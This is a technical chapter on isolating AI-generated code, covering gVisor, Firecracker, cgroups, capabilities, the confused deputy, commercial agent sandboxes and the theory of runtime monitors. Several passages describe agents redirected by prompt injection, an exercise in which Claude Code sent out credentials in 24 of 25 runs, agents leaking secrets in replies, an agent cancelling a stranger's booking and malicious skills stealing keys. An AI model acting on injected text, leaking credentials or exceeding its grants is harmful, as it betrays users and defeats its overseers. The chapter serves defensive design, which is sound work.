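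gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the module and the host's. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, followed a request to open a file through it:

1. gVisor intercepts the module's system call and hands it to the Sentry.
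2. If the file belongs to a filesystem that the Sentry keeps in its own memory, the Sentry opens it without outside help.
3. If the file is on the host, the Sentry sends a message to the Gofer, a separate process.
4. The Gofer asks the host's kernel to open the file and passes the descriptor back.
5. For later reads and writes, the Sentry uses that descriptor to call the host's kernel itself.

In the version that Young and colleagues studied, the Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls but used only 55 host system calls itself. A seccomp filter blocked all other host calls, including the one that opens files. More recent versions use about 70 host calls.

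A module that exploits an error in the Sentry therefore gains control of a process that has few permissions and cannot open a host file by itself. To go further, it would need to exploit a second error, in the Gofer or in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can reach. The Gofer must also apply the file policy correctly, because the module could read billing.csv if the Gofer opened it by mistake.

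### Firecracker

Amazon built Firecracker to run customers' programs on shared servers. It gives each program a microVM, a virtual machine with very few devices and its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor's virtualisation hardware gives the guest kernel separate page tables, which determine the memory it can address, so it cannot access the host's memory. The host runs one Firecracker process per microVM to provide the virtual devices. KVM, the part of the host's kernel that manages virtual machines, connects that process to the microVM.

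When the module requests calibration.csv, the guest kernel looks up the path on a virtual disk. If the relevant blocks are already in the guest kernel's memory, the host takes no part. Otherwise the guest kernel requests numbered blocks from the virtual disk, and the Firecracker process reads them from an image file. The host never interprets a path from the module. Agache and colleagues chose this design over sharing a directory because filesystems are large and complex, whereas Firecracker's virtual disk takes about 1,400 lines of code.

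If the guest kernel has an error, the module may gain control of everything in its virtual machine, which contains calibration.csv and the module itself. The design allows for this by treating the guest kernel as untrusted. The module would next have to exploit an error in the Firecracker process, which is about 50,000 lines of Rust, another memory-safe language. That process runs in a light sandbox with namespaces, an almost empty directory and a seccomp filter that permits 24 system calls. An error in KVM or the processor would be worse, because it could expose the host directly.

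### What the boundaries cost

The table collects measurements from three papers. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) presents Edera, a competitor to gVisor and Firecracker.

| Cost | Ordinary process | Container | gVisor | Firecracker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and stop a container | – | 1.01 s | 1.12 s | – | Young and colleagues, 2019 |
| Complete container start | – | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 2.4 s | *Goldilocks Isolation*, 2025 |
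| Boot to the first program | – | – | – | under 125 ms | Agache and colleagues, 2020 |
| Extra memory | – | no second kernel | 15 MB (design goal) | about 3 MB, plus the guest's own memory | Young and colleagues; Agache and colleagues |
| Simple system call | 0.22 µs | 0.29 µs | 0.63 µs | – | Young and colleagues, 2019 |
| Open and close a file | 2.04 µs | 2.40 µs | 28.4 µs in the Sentry, 518 µs through the Gofer | – | Young and colleagues, 2019 |
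| 4 kB disk reads per second | over 340,000 | – | – | about 13,000 | Agache and colleagues, 2020 |

Figures from different papers are not directly comparable. Young and colleagues used a server with two 8-core Intel processors and Linux 4.4, while Agache and colleagues used a 48-core Amazon server with Linux 4.15. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) cautions that storage drivers, network modes and processor core allocation also change such results. None of the three papers reports separate timings for seccomp or Landlock.

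The two start-up times for Firecracker differ by a factor of about 20 because they measure different things. The 125-millisecond figure covers only the boot, with a stripped-down guest kernel and no network. In the same tests, Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer. *Goldilocks Isolation* timed everything needed to get a container running, which is closer to what an operator would experience with ready-made tools.

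gVisor's cost depends heavily on what the module does. A call that the Sentry can answer alone takes about three times as long as a native one, but the same call took 45.5 microseconds when it went through the Gofer. The gVisor project (2021) gave a less favourable figure for interception alone, about 800 nanoseconds against 70 for a native call. The 518 microseconds for opening a file are out of date, since the project (2023) later acknowledged the Gofer's "significant overhead" and redesigned how gVisor reaches local files. The method of interception matters too. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, the one that uses KVM is fast but runs poorly inside another virtual machine, which is often what a cloud customer rents.

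Firecracker's rate of disk reads was low because it handled requests one at a time, a limitation its developers expected to remove. A single small read took only 49 microseconds longer than on the bare machine.

For the tank, almost none of this matters once the module is running. Even reopening calibration.csv through the 2019 Gofer in every period would take only 0.5% of the 100 milliseconds. If the host also needs answers for 10,000 simulated demand patterns, it can send all the patterns in one message. Start-up matters more, because a 2.4-second start means 24 missing proposals. Amazon avoids such delays by keeping a small pool of microVMs already booted. The average number needed is the rate of new starts multiplied by the time each takes, so one spare is plenty for a module that fails once a day.

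### Resource limits

A module can stay inside every one of these boundaries and still stop the host from working, for example by filling the disk both of them use. On Linux, cgroups handle most of the necessary limits:

- **Processor time.** The operator sets a quota, such as 20 milliseconds in every 100. When the module has used it up, the kernel pauses the module until the next period.
- **Memory.** If the module reaches its ceiling and the kernel cannot free any of its memory, the kernel kills a process in the module's group.
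- **Processes.** When the module reaches the maximum number, its attempts to start another one fail.
- **Disk.** Cgroups can limit how fast the module reads and writes, but not how much space it fills. That takes a filesystem quota or a virtual disk of fixed size.

These limits protect the host, but a badly chosen one can make a module fail. If the tank module needs 30 milliseconds of computing per proposal and has the quota above, it computes for 20 milliseconds, waits until the next period and finishes after 110 milliseconds, missing its deadline. The operator should therefore measure the slowest normal calculation before setting the quota. Limits also do not reserve any resources for the host. If the modules' limits add up to more than the machine has, the host may still run short unless the operator reserves a share for it.

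With Firecracker, the operator sets the guest's memory and number of cores, and can limit its disk and network traffic with a token bucket. Tokens arrive at a steady rate, each operation uses some, and the device waits when none are left. Agache and colleagues put this limiter in the virtual device, outside the guest's control, because each request also uses processor time in Firecracker and the host's kernel.

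Modules can still interfere with each other when their limits are well chosen. In *Locked In, Leaked Out*, Anjali and Swift (2025) point out that programs on one kernel share its internal data structures, and that the kernel protects many of these with locks that only one program can hold at a time. Two modules that create files in separate directories and stay within their quotas may still wait for each other, because the kernel records both files in the same table.

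Anjali and Swift built a tool that records every lock a program takes in the host's kernel, and measured how far two programs can interfere by the locks they have in common. They switched off processor features that would have added interference from the hardware. The most common sources of interference were the journal in which the filesystem records pending changes and the kernel's memory allocator. Their method doesn't cover data that programs share without locks, so it probably understates the interference. Their work also suggests that the right boundary depends on the workload. Two programs that only compute and make no system calls may be perfectly isolated from each other's use of the kernel in ordinary processes. A tank module that reads one number and writes another comes close to this, but not if it also writes a log entry every millisecond.

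### What virtualisation leaves exposed

Virtualisation replaces the wide system call interface with a narrower one, but the code behind it can still have errors. Virtual devices are the most obvious part of that code, because they run outside the guest and process whatever it sends. QEMU, the traditional program for this work, emulates more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker offers only a network card, a disk, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. A supervisor can reduce the exposure further by leaving out devices the module doesn't need, starting with the network card.

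The hypervisor sits beneath the devices and divides the processor and memory between virtual machines. KVM adds about 120,000 lines to the host's kernel and runs with full privileges. Firecracker also relies on the host's ordinary scheduler, memory manager and storage code, so the whole Linux kernel stays in the trusted computing base, although the guest can reach much less of it. Agache and colleagues accept this larger base because its components have been heavily used for years. They cite a finding that only 3% of kernel bugs lie in frequently used code, and say that in their experience programs like Firecracker mostly use that code. This is encouraging, although a single bug can be enough for an attacker.

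All of these boundaries share the hardware, including caches and memory chips, so timing leaks remain possible even between virtual machines. Agache and colleagues consider a long list of precautions necessary in a public cloud:

- Stop two programs from running on one processor core at the same time.
- Switch on the kernel's protections against Spectre and similar leaks.
- Turn off swapping and the merging of identical memory pages.
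- Avoid sharing files between virtual machines.
- Choose memory chips that resist disturbance from neighbouring cells.

They leave the operator to deal with leaks through power use and temperature. Shared storage remains a problem, and *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) reports leaks across both containers and virtual machines.

### Choosing a boundary for the tank module

One argument for a light boundary is that the module does very little. If the supervisor opens the calibration table and the channels for the reading and the proposed setting, the module can run with a filter that permits few system calls beyond read, write and exit. It can then reach less of the host's kernel than a typical program in Docker. A process also starts quickly, adds no second kernel to patch, and can run on a small industrial controller whose processor may not support virtualisation.

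This argument holds only while the module stays simple. A module written in Python, or one that loads a supplier's library, needs many more system calls, and its next version may need different ones. Each time the filter breaks the module, an engineer is likely to permit another call, and a kernel bug reachable through any permitted call can give the module control of the valve. If an AI agent revises the module every day, nobody will have time to review the filter as often as the code changes.

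With a microVM, the operator doesn't have to predict which system calls the module will make, because the module can use every feature of the guest kernel without gaining access to more of the host kernel. A microVM also protects the host better against a malicious module. The drawbacks are mainly a slower start, some extra memory use, a second kernel to maintain and more parts that can fail. gVisor is an intermediate option, useful where hardware virtualisation isn't available.

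A process with seccomp, Landlock and resource limits seems sufficient for a short module that only computes and that an engineer has read. For generated code that nobody has examined, or anything with a large set of libraries, the microVM is worth its overhead, especially since keeping a spare ready removes most of the delay. The tank's module could also run on a separate small computer that shares no kernel, cache or disk with the controller, because ten readings and ten settings a second fit easily through a serial cable. A cloud provider with thousands of customers does not have this option.

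## Permissions, network access and credentials for AI-generated code

Even a strong sandbox protects little if the operator gives the code inside it too much access. Suppose an AI agent revises the tank module whenever the water level drifts, and the supervisor runs everything the agent writes in a microVM. If the operator mounts the controller's whole disk in that microVM and gives it a network card, the generated code can read billing.csv and send it anywhere without exploiting a bug.

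The agent needs more access than the module it writes does. It has to read the module's source code and a record of past levels, download libraries, fetch a demand forecast from the water company's password-protected server, and submit each new version to an engineer. The operator can grant each kind of access broadly or narrowly.

### Capabilities, brokers and the confused deputy

The narrowest kind of grant is a capability, a reference that carries permission to use a specific resource and that a program can't forge. An open file descriptor on Linux works much like this. A module can't turn its descriptor for calibration.csv into one for billing.csv, because the kernel keeps the table of what each descriptor refers to.

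Most systems instead attach to each file a list of the user accounts that may use it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argue that the two approaches differ, although in theory both hold the same information, with an access list as one column of a table like Anderson's and a program's set of capabilities as one row. Under access lists, a program names a file and the system separately checks whether the program's account may use it, while a capability both names the thing and permits its use. Every program a user starts also normally gets all of that user's permissions, whereas each running program can hold its own capabilities. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved in a formal model that the two approaches are fundamentally different.

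The operator can also give a permission to a trusted component, called a broker, that acts for the module, instead of to the module itself. If a broker fetches the demand forecast, the agent needs neither the network nor the password. But the module may be able to get the broker to misuse permissions that the module lacks.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had a compiler with permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the records.

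The compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when the operators gave the compiler permission to write in its directory. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. With capabilities, the user would pass the compiler a reference to the debugging file, and a user with no capability for the billing file couldn't pass a reference to it.

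If the tank's supervisor used a broker that saves the agent's test reports under any file name the agent supplies, it would repeat Tymshare's mistake. The supervisor can avoid this by opening one report file in advance and letting the broker write only to that file.

A supervisor also needs a way to revoke capabilities. Miller and colleagues describe a method that doesn't change the capability itself. The supervisor gives the agent a reference to a small forwarding program, which passes each request on to the real resource, and keeps the ability to turn the forwarding off. If the agent has passed its reference to another program, turning off the forwarding cuts off that program too, because it only had access through the forwarder.

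An AI agent is also a deputy with two sources of authority. It acts with the user's permissions while reading web pages, files and messages from strangers, and text in that material can redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection. Hardy's remedy is difficult to apply inside the agent. A compiler can use one capability for statistics and another for debugging output, but a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's text in the same stream and cannot reliably separate the authority behind them. The components around the model therefore have to enforce that separation.

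### Anthropic's three designs

An agent's control loop is an ordinary program that sends the model the conversation so far, carries out the action the model proposes and returns the result to the model. The loop and the code the agent writes can run in different places. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes three arrangements the company built, for Claude.ai (mainly a chat service), Claude Code (a programming agent for developers) and Claude Cowork (an agent for general office work).

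| | Claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control loop | Anthropic's servers | user's machine, outside the sandbox | first inside a virtual machine, now outside it on the user's machine |
| Generated code | gVisor container on the servers | operating-system sandbox | local virtual machine |
| User's files within reach | none | working folder for writing, most of the disk for reading | folders that the user mounts |
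| Who may grant exceptions | not the user | the user, within limits an administrator can set | the user chooses folders, the administrator restricts the choice |
| What a failure can reach | the session's container | the working folder, plus anything readable | the mounted folders, plus any services the user connects |

Claude.ai is the simplest case because its container has no access to the user's machine and disappears after the session. Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and isolate customers from one another. The drawback is that the agent has no lasting workspace and can't work on the user's own files.

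At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew. The approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most of the requests may have been harmless. The share of harmful requests that users approved would be a better measure, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

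The company then added a sandbox built on operating system features, and permission requests fell by 84%. InfoQ (2026) repeats both percentages as Anthropic's own figures, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) shows that the 84% came from use inside the company. That figure measures interruptions, not safety. A developer who used to see 100 requests a day would now see 16 and may read those more carefully, but the protection comes from the actions the operating system blocks.

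By default, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands in the sandbox can read nearly the whole disk, including the files where developers usually keep passwords for cloud services. Anthropic's summary gives only the local workspace as the area at risk. The commands also inherit environment variables, the named values that a program receives from the program that started it, which often include credentials. If an engineer ran the agent in the tank project's folder on a laptop, the agent's commands could read a copy of billing.csv elsewhere on the disk but couldn't change it.

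Claude Code can also run commands outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, the agent may ask the user's permission to run the command outside. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. An administrator can turn off both behaviours and block access to the password files. But a developer can still add commands to the list that runs outside the sandbox, and the administrator has no setting to prevent this.

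### Why the control loop left the virtual machine

Anthropic didn't expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands, so it used a virtual machine with fixed limits. The virtual machine mounts only the folder the user picks and one for Claude's settings, so the rest of the disk isn't visible from inside it. A folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel and would still hold if the agent took complete control of the guest.

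In the first version, the control loop also ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic valued this because no program outside could grant an exception, whereas in Claude Code a persuasive request or a tired user can lead to a command running outside the sandbox. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the loop didn't start either, and the product froze. Anthropic then moved the loop to the host and left the generated code inside, so the agent can still answer the user and help find the fault when the virtual machine doesn't start.

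Anthropic says that moving the loop to the host has minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the generated code can use. That seems right for the generated code, but the loop reads text from untrusted sources and, now that it runs on the host, is part of the trusted computing base. The layout of the first version guaranteed that nothing could grant an exception, while in the second this depends on how well Anthropic wrote the loop.

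Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These are programs on the user's machine that give the agent extra functions, such as searching a database. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and some could not work at all because they had to communicate with other programs on the host. They now run on the host like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine doesn't confine them. Anthropic lets administrators decide which ones to enable.

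The second layout is the better model for the tank, provided the part outside stays small. If the supervisor failed along with the module's microVM, it couldn't switch to the fallback controller. The supervisor doesn't need to read the agent's prose or interpret its plans, and doing so would give an attacker more ways to exploit it.

### An allowed destination is a grant

Cowork's virtual machine held, yet an outside party showed that a user's files could leave it through Anthropic's own online service, which the allowlist had to permit. Anthropic concluded that an entry on a network allowlist is a grant of every function reachable at that destination. An operator who thinks of the entry only as a place will underestimate it. For the agent that maintains the tank module, three ordinary entries might grant the following:

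| Allowed destination | Function the agent needs | Other functions it may get |
|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting site | download one library | upload files, open new projects, post messages |
| Water company's server | read tomorrow's forecast | read other districts' data, change account settings |
| Model provider | send text and receive answers | store files, use the provider's other tools |

Anthropic fixed this by checking each request's credential as well as its destination. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, now passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the token issued for that session. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

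Such filtering is harder for services that the operator doesn't run. The proxy that comes with Claude Code's sandbox allows or blocks connections by destination name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as github.com can let data out. An operator can install a proxy that decrypts the traffic and checks each request, but that proxy can read every secret that passes through it, so it has to be trustworthy too.

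Removing the destination is often simpler. The tank's supervisor can fetch the forecast every hour and save it to a file, and the operator can keep approved versions of a few libraries on a local server that accepts no uploads. The agent then needs no internet connection, except to reach the model if the agent's control loop also runs inside the boundary. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, advises treating even that connection as a possible route for data to leak.

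An agent can call a function it is allowed to use and still act on the wrong thing. CoSAI cites an agent that had legitimate access to a gym's booking service and cancelled a stranger's reservation. No sandbox would have prevented this, because the agent was supposed to use that service. Its permission didn't limit whose bookings it could change. CoSAI recommends that each permission specify who is acting, the action, the resource and any conditions. For the tank this might be "this session may read the forecast for this tank, once an hour". If the agent starts a second agent, that agent should get the same permission or a narrower one, and the request should fail if the receiving system can't express the restriction.

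### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Like a capability, a password grants a permission, but anyone who sees the password can copy it and use it later from another machine. Operators usually put passwords in environment variables, which is reasonable when only their own code runs there but a bad idea when the sandbox runs any code a model writes.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company moved credentials out of the sandbox's reach in a hosted service for long-running agents. In the first design, generated code ran in the same container as the credentials, so a successful prompt injection could expose them. Anthropic considered giving the container only tokens with narrow permissions, but argued that this relies on a guess about what the model can't do with them, and that the guess becomes less reliable as models improve.

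Claude Code's web version, which runs in the cloud, applies the idea to git, the standard tool for storing versions of source code. If the tank's agent worked this way, submitting a new version would take three steps:

1. The agent's code sends the new version to a broker outside the sandbox, with a credential made for this broker.
2. The broker checks the credential and the content of the request, for example that it changes only the branch set aside for the agent.
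3. The broker attaches the real access token and forwards the request to the code-hosting site.

The check in the second step is easy to leave out because the arrangement appears to work without it. Hiding the token prevents theft but not misuse. A broker that attached the token to every request would have the same flaw as Hardy's compiler, because the agent could change any project the token covers without seeing the token.

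Some outside evidence suggests that the separation works as described. Pluto Security tested Anthropic's hosted service and found that credentials from the service's vault, a protected store outside the sandbox, never entered the sandbox. It also found that the default network setting allowed unrestricted internet access, so the defaults protect credentials well but give little protection to other data.

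Credentials need to be kept away from an agent even when its network access is blocked. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the company's red team reports that agents sometimes revealed secrets from their environment in ordinary replies, even where network controls had stopped direct transfers. Network controls can't prevent this, because an agent has to be able to reply. Relying on the model to behave well isn't enough either. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, and Claude Code sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

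Some tasks need a credential inside the sandbox. For these, NVIDIA recommends a short-lived token with few permissions that stops working as soon as the task is done. A broker can issue such tokens on request. Similarly, for each session, Cowork gives its virtual machine a token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

A short lifetime protects a credential against later misuse much better than against immediate misuse. Suppose the tank's agent gets a token for the forecast server that is valid for ten minutes. Someone who finds it in a log the next day can't use it, but a program that makes ten requests a second could make 6,000 before the token expires. If a task needs only one forecast, the broker should also limit the token to that forecast and to a few requests.

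### Google's defaults and NVIDIA's advice

Other companies have reached similar designs. Google announced sandboxes for its Cloud Run hosting service in July 2026, as a public preview. A customer's program can start one inside its own container to run generated code. The in-house attackers at NVIDIA also published a list of controls for agents that write and run code, in NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. Their choices differ in places that matter:

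| | Claude Code's sandbox, by default | Cloud Run sandbox, by default | NVIDIA's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | most of the disk | the files in the host's container | the workspace, with few exceptions |
| Writing | the working folder | nothing | the workspace, except configuration files |
| Network | user approves each new destination | none | short allowlist, user approves anything else |
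| Environment variables | inherited | not inherited | only the credentials the task needs |

Pei and Block (2026), in *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes*, present Google's defaults as strict. This is true for the network and environment variables, and the sandbox can't call the metadata server, an internal service from which programs in Google's cloud can obtain credentials. But Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run* shows that generated code can read the files of the container around it, including billing.csv or a password file if the operator had packed them there. A single option opens outbound network access, and the documentation describes no list of permitted destinations to go with it. An operator who needs one forecast from one server would do better to fetch it outside the sandbox and pass it in.

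In a demonstration by Pei and Block, a service started, ran and stopped 1,000 sandboxes with an average delay of 500 milliseconds. That is fast enough for testing a new version of the tank module. But if the host started a new sandbox for every proposal, it would miss five valve settings during each delay, so a live module would have to stay running.

NVIDIA's strictest rule is that the operating system should block an agent from changing its configuration files anywhere, even in its own workspace, with no option for the user to approve an exception. Only the user should edit these files, by hand, because many agents read from them commands to run at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported related flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code, which acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code now waits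 for the user's agreement before it reads those settings.

The two companies disagree about whether a program should remember approvals. When a Claude Code user approves a new network destination, the program adds it to the allowed list. NVIDIA says that a program should never store approvals, because an attacker can later exploit one that the user gave for a good reason. But asking every time produces more requests, and NVIDIA warns that users get into the habit of approving them. To keep requests rare, it recommends that the organisation forbid some actions outright, even if the user would approve them, and let the agent work freely in its workspace and perform a short list of other operations. The agent then asks a person only about everything else. This works if the list fits the job, which is realistic for a narrow task like the tank's, but a general office assistant will keep producing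 cases that nobody listed.

All three companies have a commercial interest in the advice they give. Google charges for the computing capacity its sandboxes run on and contrasts them with rivals that "charge high premiums". NVIDIA recommends its own OpenShell among the places to run commands, and promotes it partly for its way of adding credentials outside the sandbox. Anthropic wants customers to let its agents do more. The advice is still credible, because much of it makes the products less convenient and because limits on network access and inherited credentials follow from least privilege. Claims about speed, cost and how secure a particular product is deserve more caution.

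### Tool servers and agent skills

An agent's permissions also include whatever its tools can do. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing and calling functions. A tool server may run on the user's machine, or another company may run it on its own computers. MCP security guidance lists the confused deputy problem among the risks for servers that pass requests to other services, because such a server may hold permissions that the requester lacks.

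An engineer can read the code of a local tool, pin its version (so that updates don't install automatically) and record its fingerprint, as with the tank module. But a remote tool may change at any time after the engineer approves it. If the tank's agent gets its forecasts from a remote tool, the program that supplies them in December may not be the one the engineer tested in June, even though its name and address are the same.

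Anthropic advises trying an unfamiliar remote tool on fake data first, in a setting where it can do little harm. This test will expose a careless tool, but it is weak evidence about a malicious one, because the tool's owner can wait for real data before doing harm.

A local tool may run with all of the user's permissions, so it isn't safer than a remote one in every way. *Secure agent setup*, from the open-source project Apache Magpie, describes several layers of protection around Claude Code and states that they don't defend against a malicious tool server on the user's own machine. A remote tool can't read the local disk by itself, but it receives everything the agent sends to it. The safest combination is a pinned local tool in its own sandbox. Anthropic's published sandbox software can confine tool servers as well as commands, and NVIDIA recommends extending the sandbox to everything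 the agent starts.

Pinning prevents a tool's code from changing but does not control the data the tool returns. A trustworthy program that fetches documents can still return one that contains a prompt injection. Anthropic therefore checks tool outputs before the model reads them. If the check comes later, the log may show only a permitted request that the agent made with valid credentials.

Agent skills make code and data even harder to distinguish, because a skill's procedure can be a program or plain English that the model interprets. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable module with four parts, S = (C, π, T, R): the condition for using the skill (C), the procedure (π), the condition for stopping (T), and the interface through which an agent calls it (R). A skill for maintaining the tank module might apply when the level drifts by more than 5%, describe how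 to adjust and test the code, stop when the tests pass, and take the tank's number as input.

Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a large marketplace and used them to steal passwords and access keys. Refusing all skills, however, would mean losing useful ones. In a benchmark they cite, skills that people had selected and checked raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. A small, checked collection therefore looks better than an open marketplace for both performance and security.

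Checking a skill is harder than checking a module. LFI's verifier can reject machine code because every permitted instruction has a known effect. The effect of a skill's English sentences depends on the model that reads them and may change when the operator switches to a newer model. An engineer should still read a skill and pin its version. But reading it can't establish what the agent will do with it, so the operator has to choose the agent's permissions assuming that a skill may lead it to use any of them.

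## What a monitor can observe and enforce

Limiting a module's permissions doesn't control how it uses the ones it has. Suppose the tank module may read levels.csv, a record of past water levels that shows when the households are away, and may also ask a server for a demand forecast. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the module send the record to the server. The operator could add a rule that the module may not send anything over the network after reading the file, so it has to fetch the forecast first. An allowlist of files and destinations can't express this rule, because whether the module may send data depends on whether it has already read the file, which the monitor has to track.

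### Rules a monitor can enforce by halting the module

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules the simplest kind of monitor can enforce. This monitor intercepts each step just before the module takes it, and either allows the step or halts the module. Because it doesn't analyse the module's code, it can base this decision only on the steps so far, and not on what the module will do next or might have done instead. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way.

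Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. The term is technical and has no special connection with physical safety. A safety property meets three conditions:

- Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone, and not on other runs the module could have produced.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
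- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

The second condition matters because the module might stop at any time. If the monitor allowed a violation that later steps could repair, the module might stop before taking them.

The rule about levels.csv meets all three conditions. Schneider writes such rules as security automata. A security automaton is a simple machine that is always in some state, and each step of the module either moves it to a permitted next state or has no permitted move. This rule needs two states:

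| Current state | Module reads levels.csv | Module sends | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| File not read | change to "file read" | allow | allow |
| File read | allow | halt the module | allow |

Here are two runs of the module, with the state after each step:

| Step | First run | State | Second run | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request the forecast | file not read | read levels.csv | file read |
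| 2 | read levels.csv | file read | return 40 | file read |
| 3 | return 40 | file read | request the forecast | none, so the module halts |

In the second run, the monitor halts the module before the request leaves because the rule forbids it, even though it may be the same harmless request as in the first run. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent leaks generally enforce a stricter rule than the operator wants. A rule that forbids every run would prevent all leaks, but it would also leave the tank without a module.

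The automaton also depends on a correct definition of each step. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and the definition of "send" has to include them all. The module must also be unable to change the automaton's state. If the module can save data that survives a restart, the supervisor has to save the automaton's state too. Otherwise the restarted module could still have the contents of levels.csv while the automaton is back in "file not read".

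These monitors are easy to combine. The operator can write one automaton for the file and another that forbids moving the valve by more than 10 points at once, and halt the module if it breaks either rule.

### Two rules that halting can't enforce

"Every request is eventually answered" is not a safety property, because at no point in a run has the module definitely broken the rule. If the host requests a setting and the module has not answered after an hour, it could still answer a second later. Halting the module would only guarantee that it never answers.

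Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property without making it enforceable. "Every request is answered within 100 milliseconds" is a safety property because a violation is detectable as soon as the time is up. Schneider's monitor can't enforce it, because the deadline can still pass after the monitor halts the module. A watchdog can detect the missed deadline, but something other than the module then has to supply the response.

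A monitor also cannot enforce the policy "the outputs reveal nothing about the secret", but for a different reason. Suppose the secret is whether the households are away. One module returns 40 or 41 at random whether they are away or not, so its output reveals nothing about the secret. A second module returns 40 when the households are at home and 41 when they are away, so its output reveals the secret. But every run of the second module is also a possible run of the first. If a monitor judges runs one at a time and accepts every run of the first module, it must also accept every run of the second.

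The operator can instead impose a stricter rule, such as denying the module any access to the record, or analyse the code before loading it. Schneider's result does not apply to an analysis that covers all of a program's possible runs, and he left open how much more such an analysis could enforce.

### Holding back and inserting actions

Instead of halting the module at its first bad step, a monitor can substitute an acceptable one. Schneider mentions such monitors but considers the difference immaterial. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can hold actions back until it has observed more of the module's behavior. The paper models such a monitor as an edit automaton, which can suppress actions the module attempts and insert actions on the module's behalf.

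Suppose the module may adjust two calibration values, the sensor's offset and its scale, provided that it then writes an entry in the audit log. A monitor that can only halt the module has no good response to the first adjustment. If it halts the module, it blocks a run that might have been correct. If it allows the adjustment and the module then crashes, the change stays in place without an audit entry. An edit automaton lets the module believe that each adjustment has gone through:

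| Module attempts | What takes effect | What the monitor holds back |
|---|---|---|
| change the offset | nothing | offset |
| change the scale | nothing | offset, scale |
| write the audit entry | offset, scale, audit entry | nothing |

If the module crashes after the second step, neither change takes effect. Databases use the same idea for transactions, which take effect completely or not at all.

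Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever takes effect obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that the monitor preserves the effect of runs that already obey the rule. They proved that an edit automaton can meet both requirements for any renewal property, as long as a program can decide whether each partial run is acceptable and doing nothing counts as acceptable. Under a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to points where everything so far is acceptable. The audit rule qualifies because each completed entry is such a point. Every safety property is also a renewal property, so edit automata can enforce every property that Schneider's monitors can.

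Edit automata still can't enforce "every request is eventually answered" in general. Ligatti and colleagues discuss a similar rule, that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens the next resource before closing the last one, it may obey the rule without ever reaching a point when everything is closed. The monitor would then never release the actions it holds back. Edit automata also can't rule out information leaks, because they too observe only one run at a time.

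A monitor can't delay every action. It can't hold back an email and report it as sent if the module needs the reply before it continues. Delaying a valve setting is also a problem, because a setting that was right for the water level ten seconds ago may be wrong now. But the monitor can replace a setting immediately. If the module proposes 100 for a nearly full tank, the monitor can suppress the 100 and insert 20 without interrupting the module, provided that a trusted component has determined that 20 is acceptable.

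### Where to observe the module

Both kinds of monitor need accurate information about what the module is doing. The supervisor can collect it in several places, and the module has a different degree of influence over each:

| Observation point | What the monitor can learn | What the module can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the module | variables, function calls, stated reasons | everything, unless something protects the checks |
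| System calls | which files it opens, what it reads and writes | its choice of calls and their contents |
| Network | destination, amount, timing, and contents without encryption | contents, timing and encryption |
| Physical result | water level and flow, from separate sensors | only what it can change through the valve |

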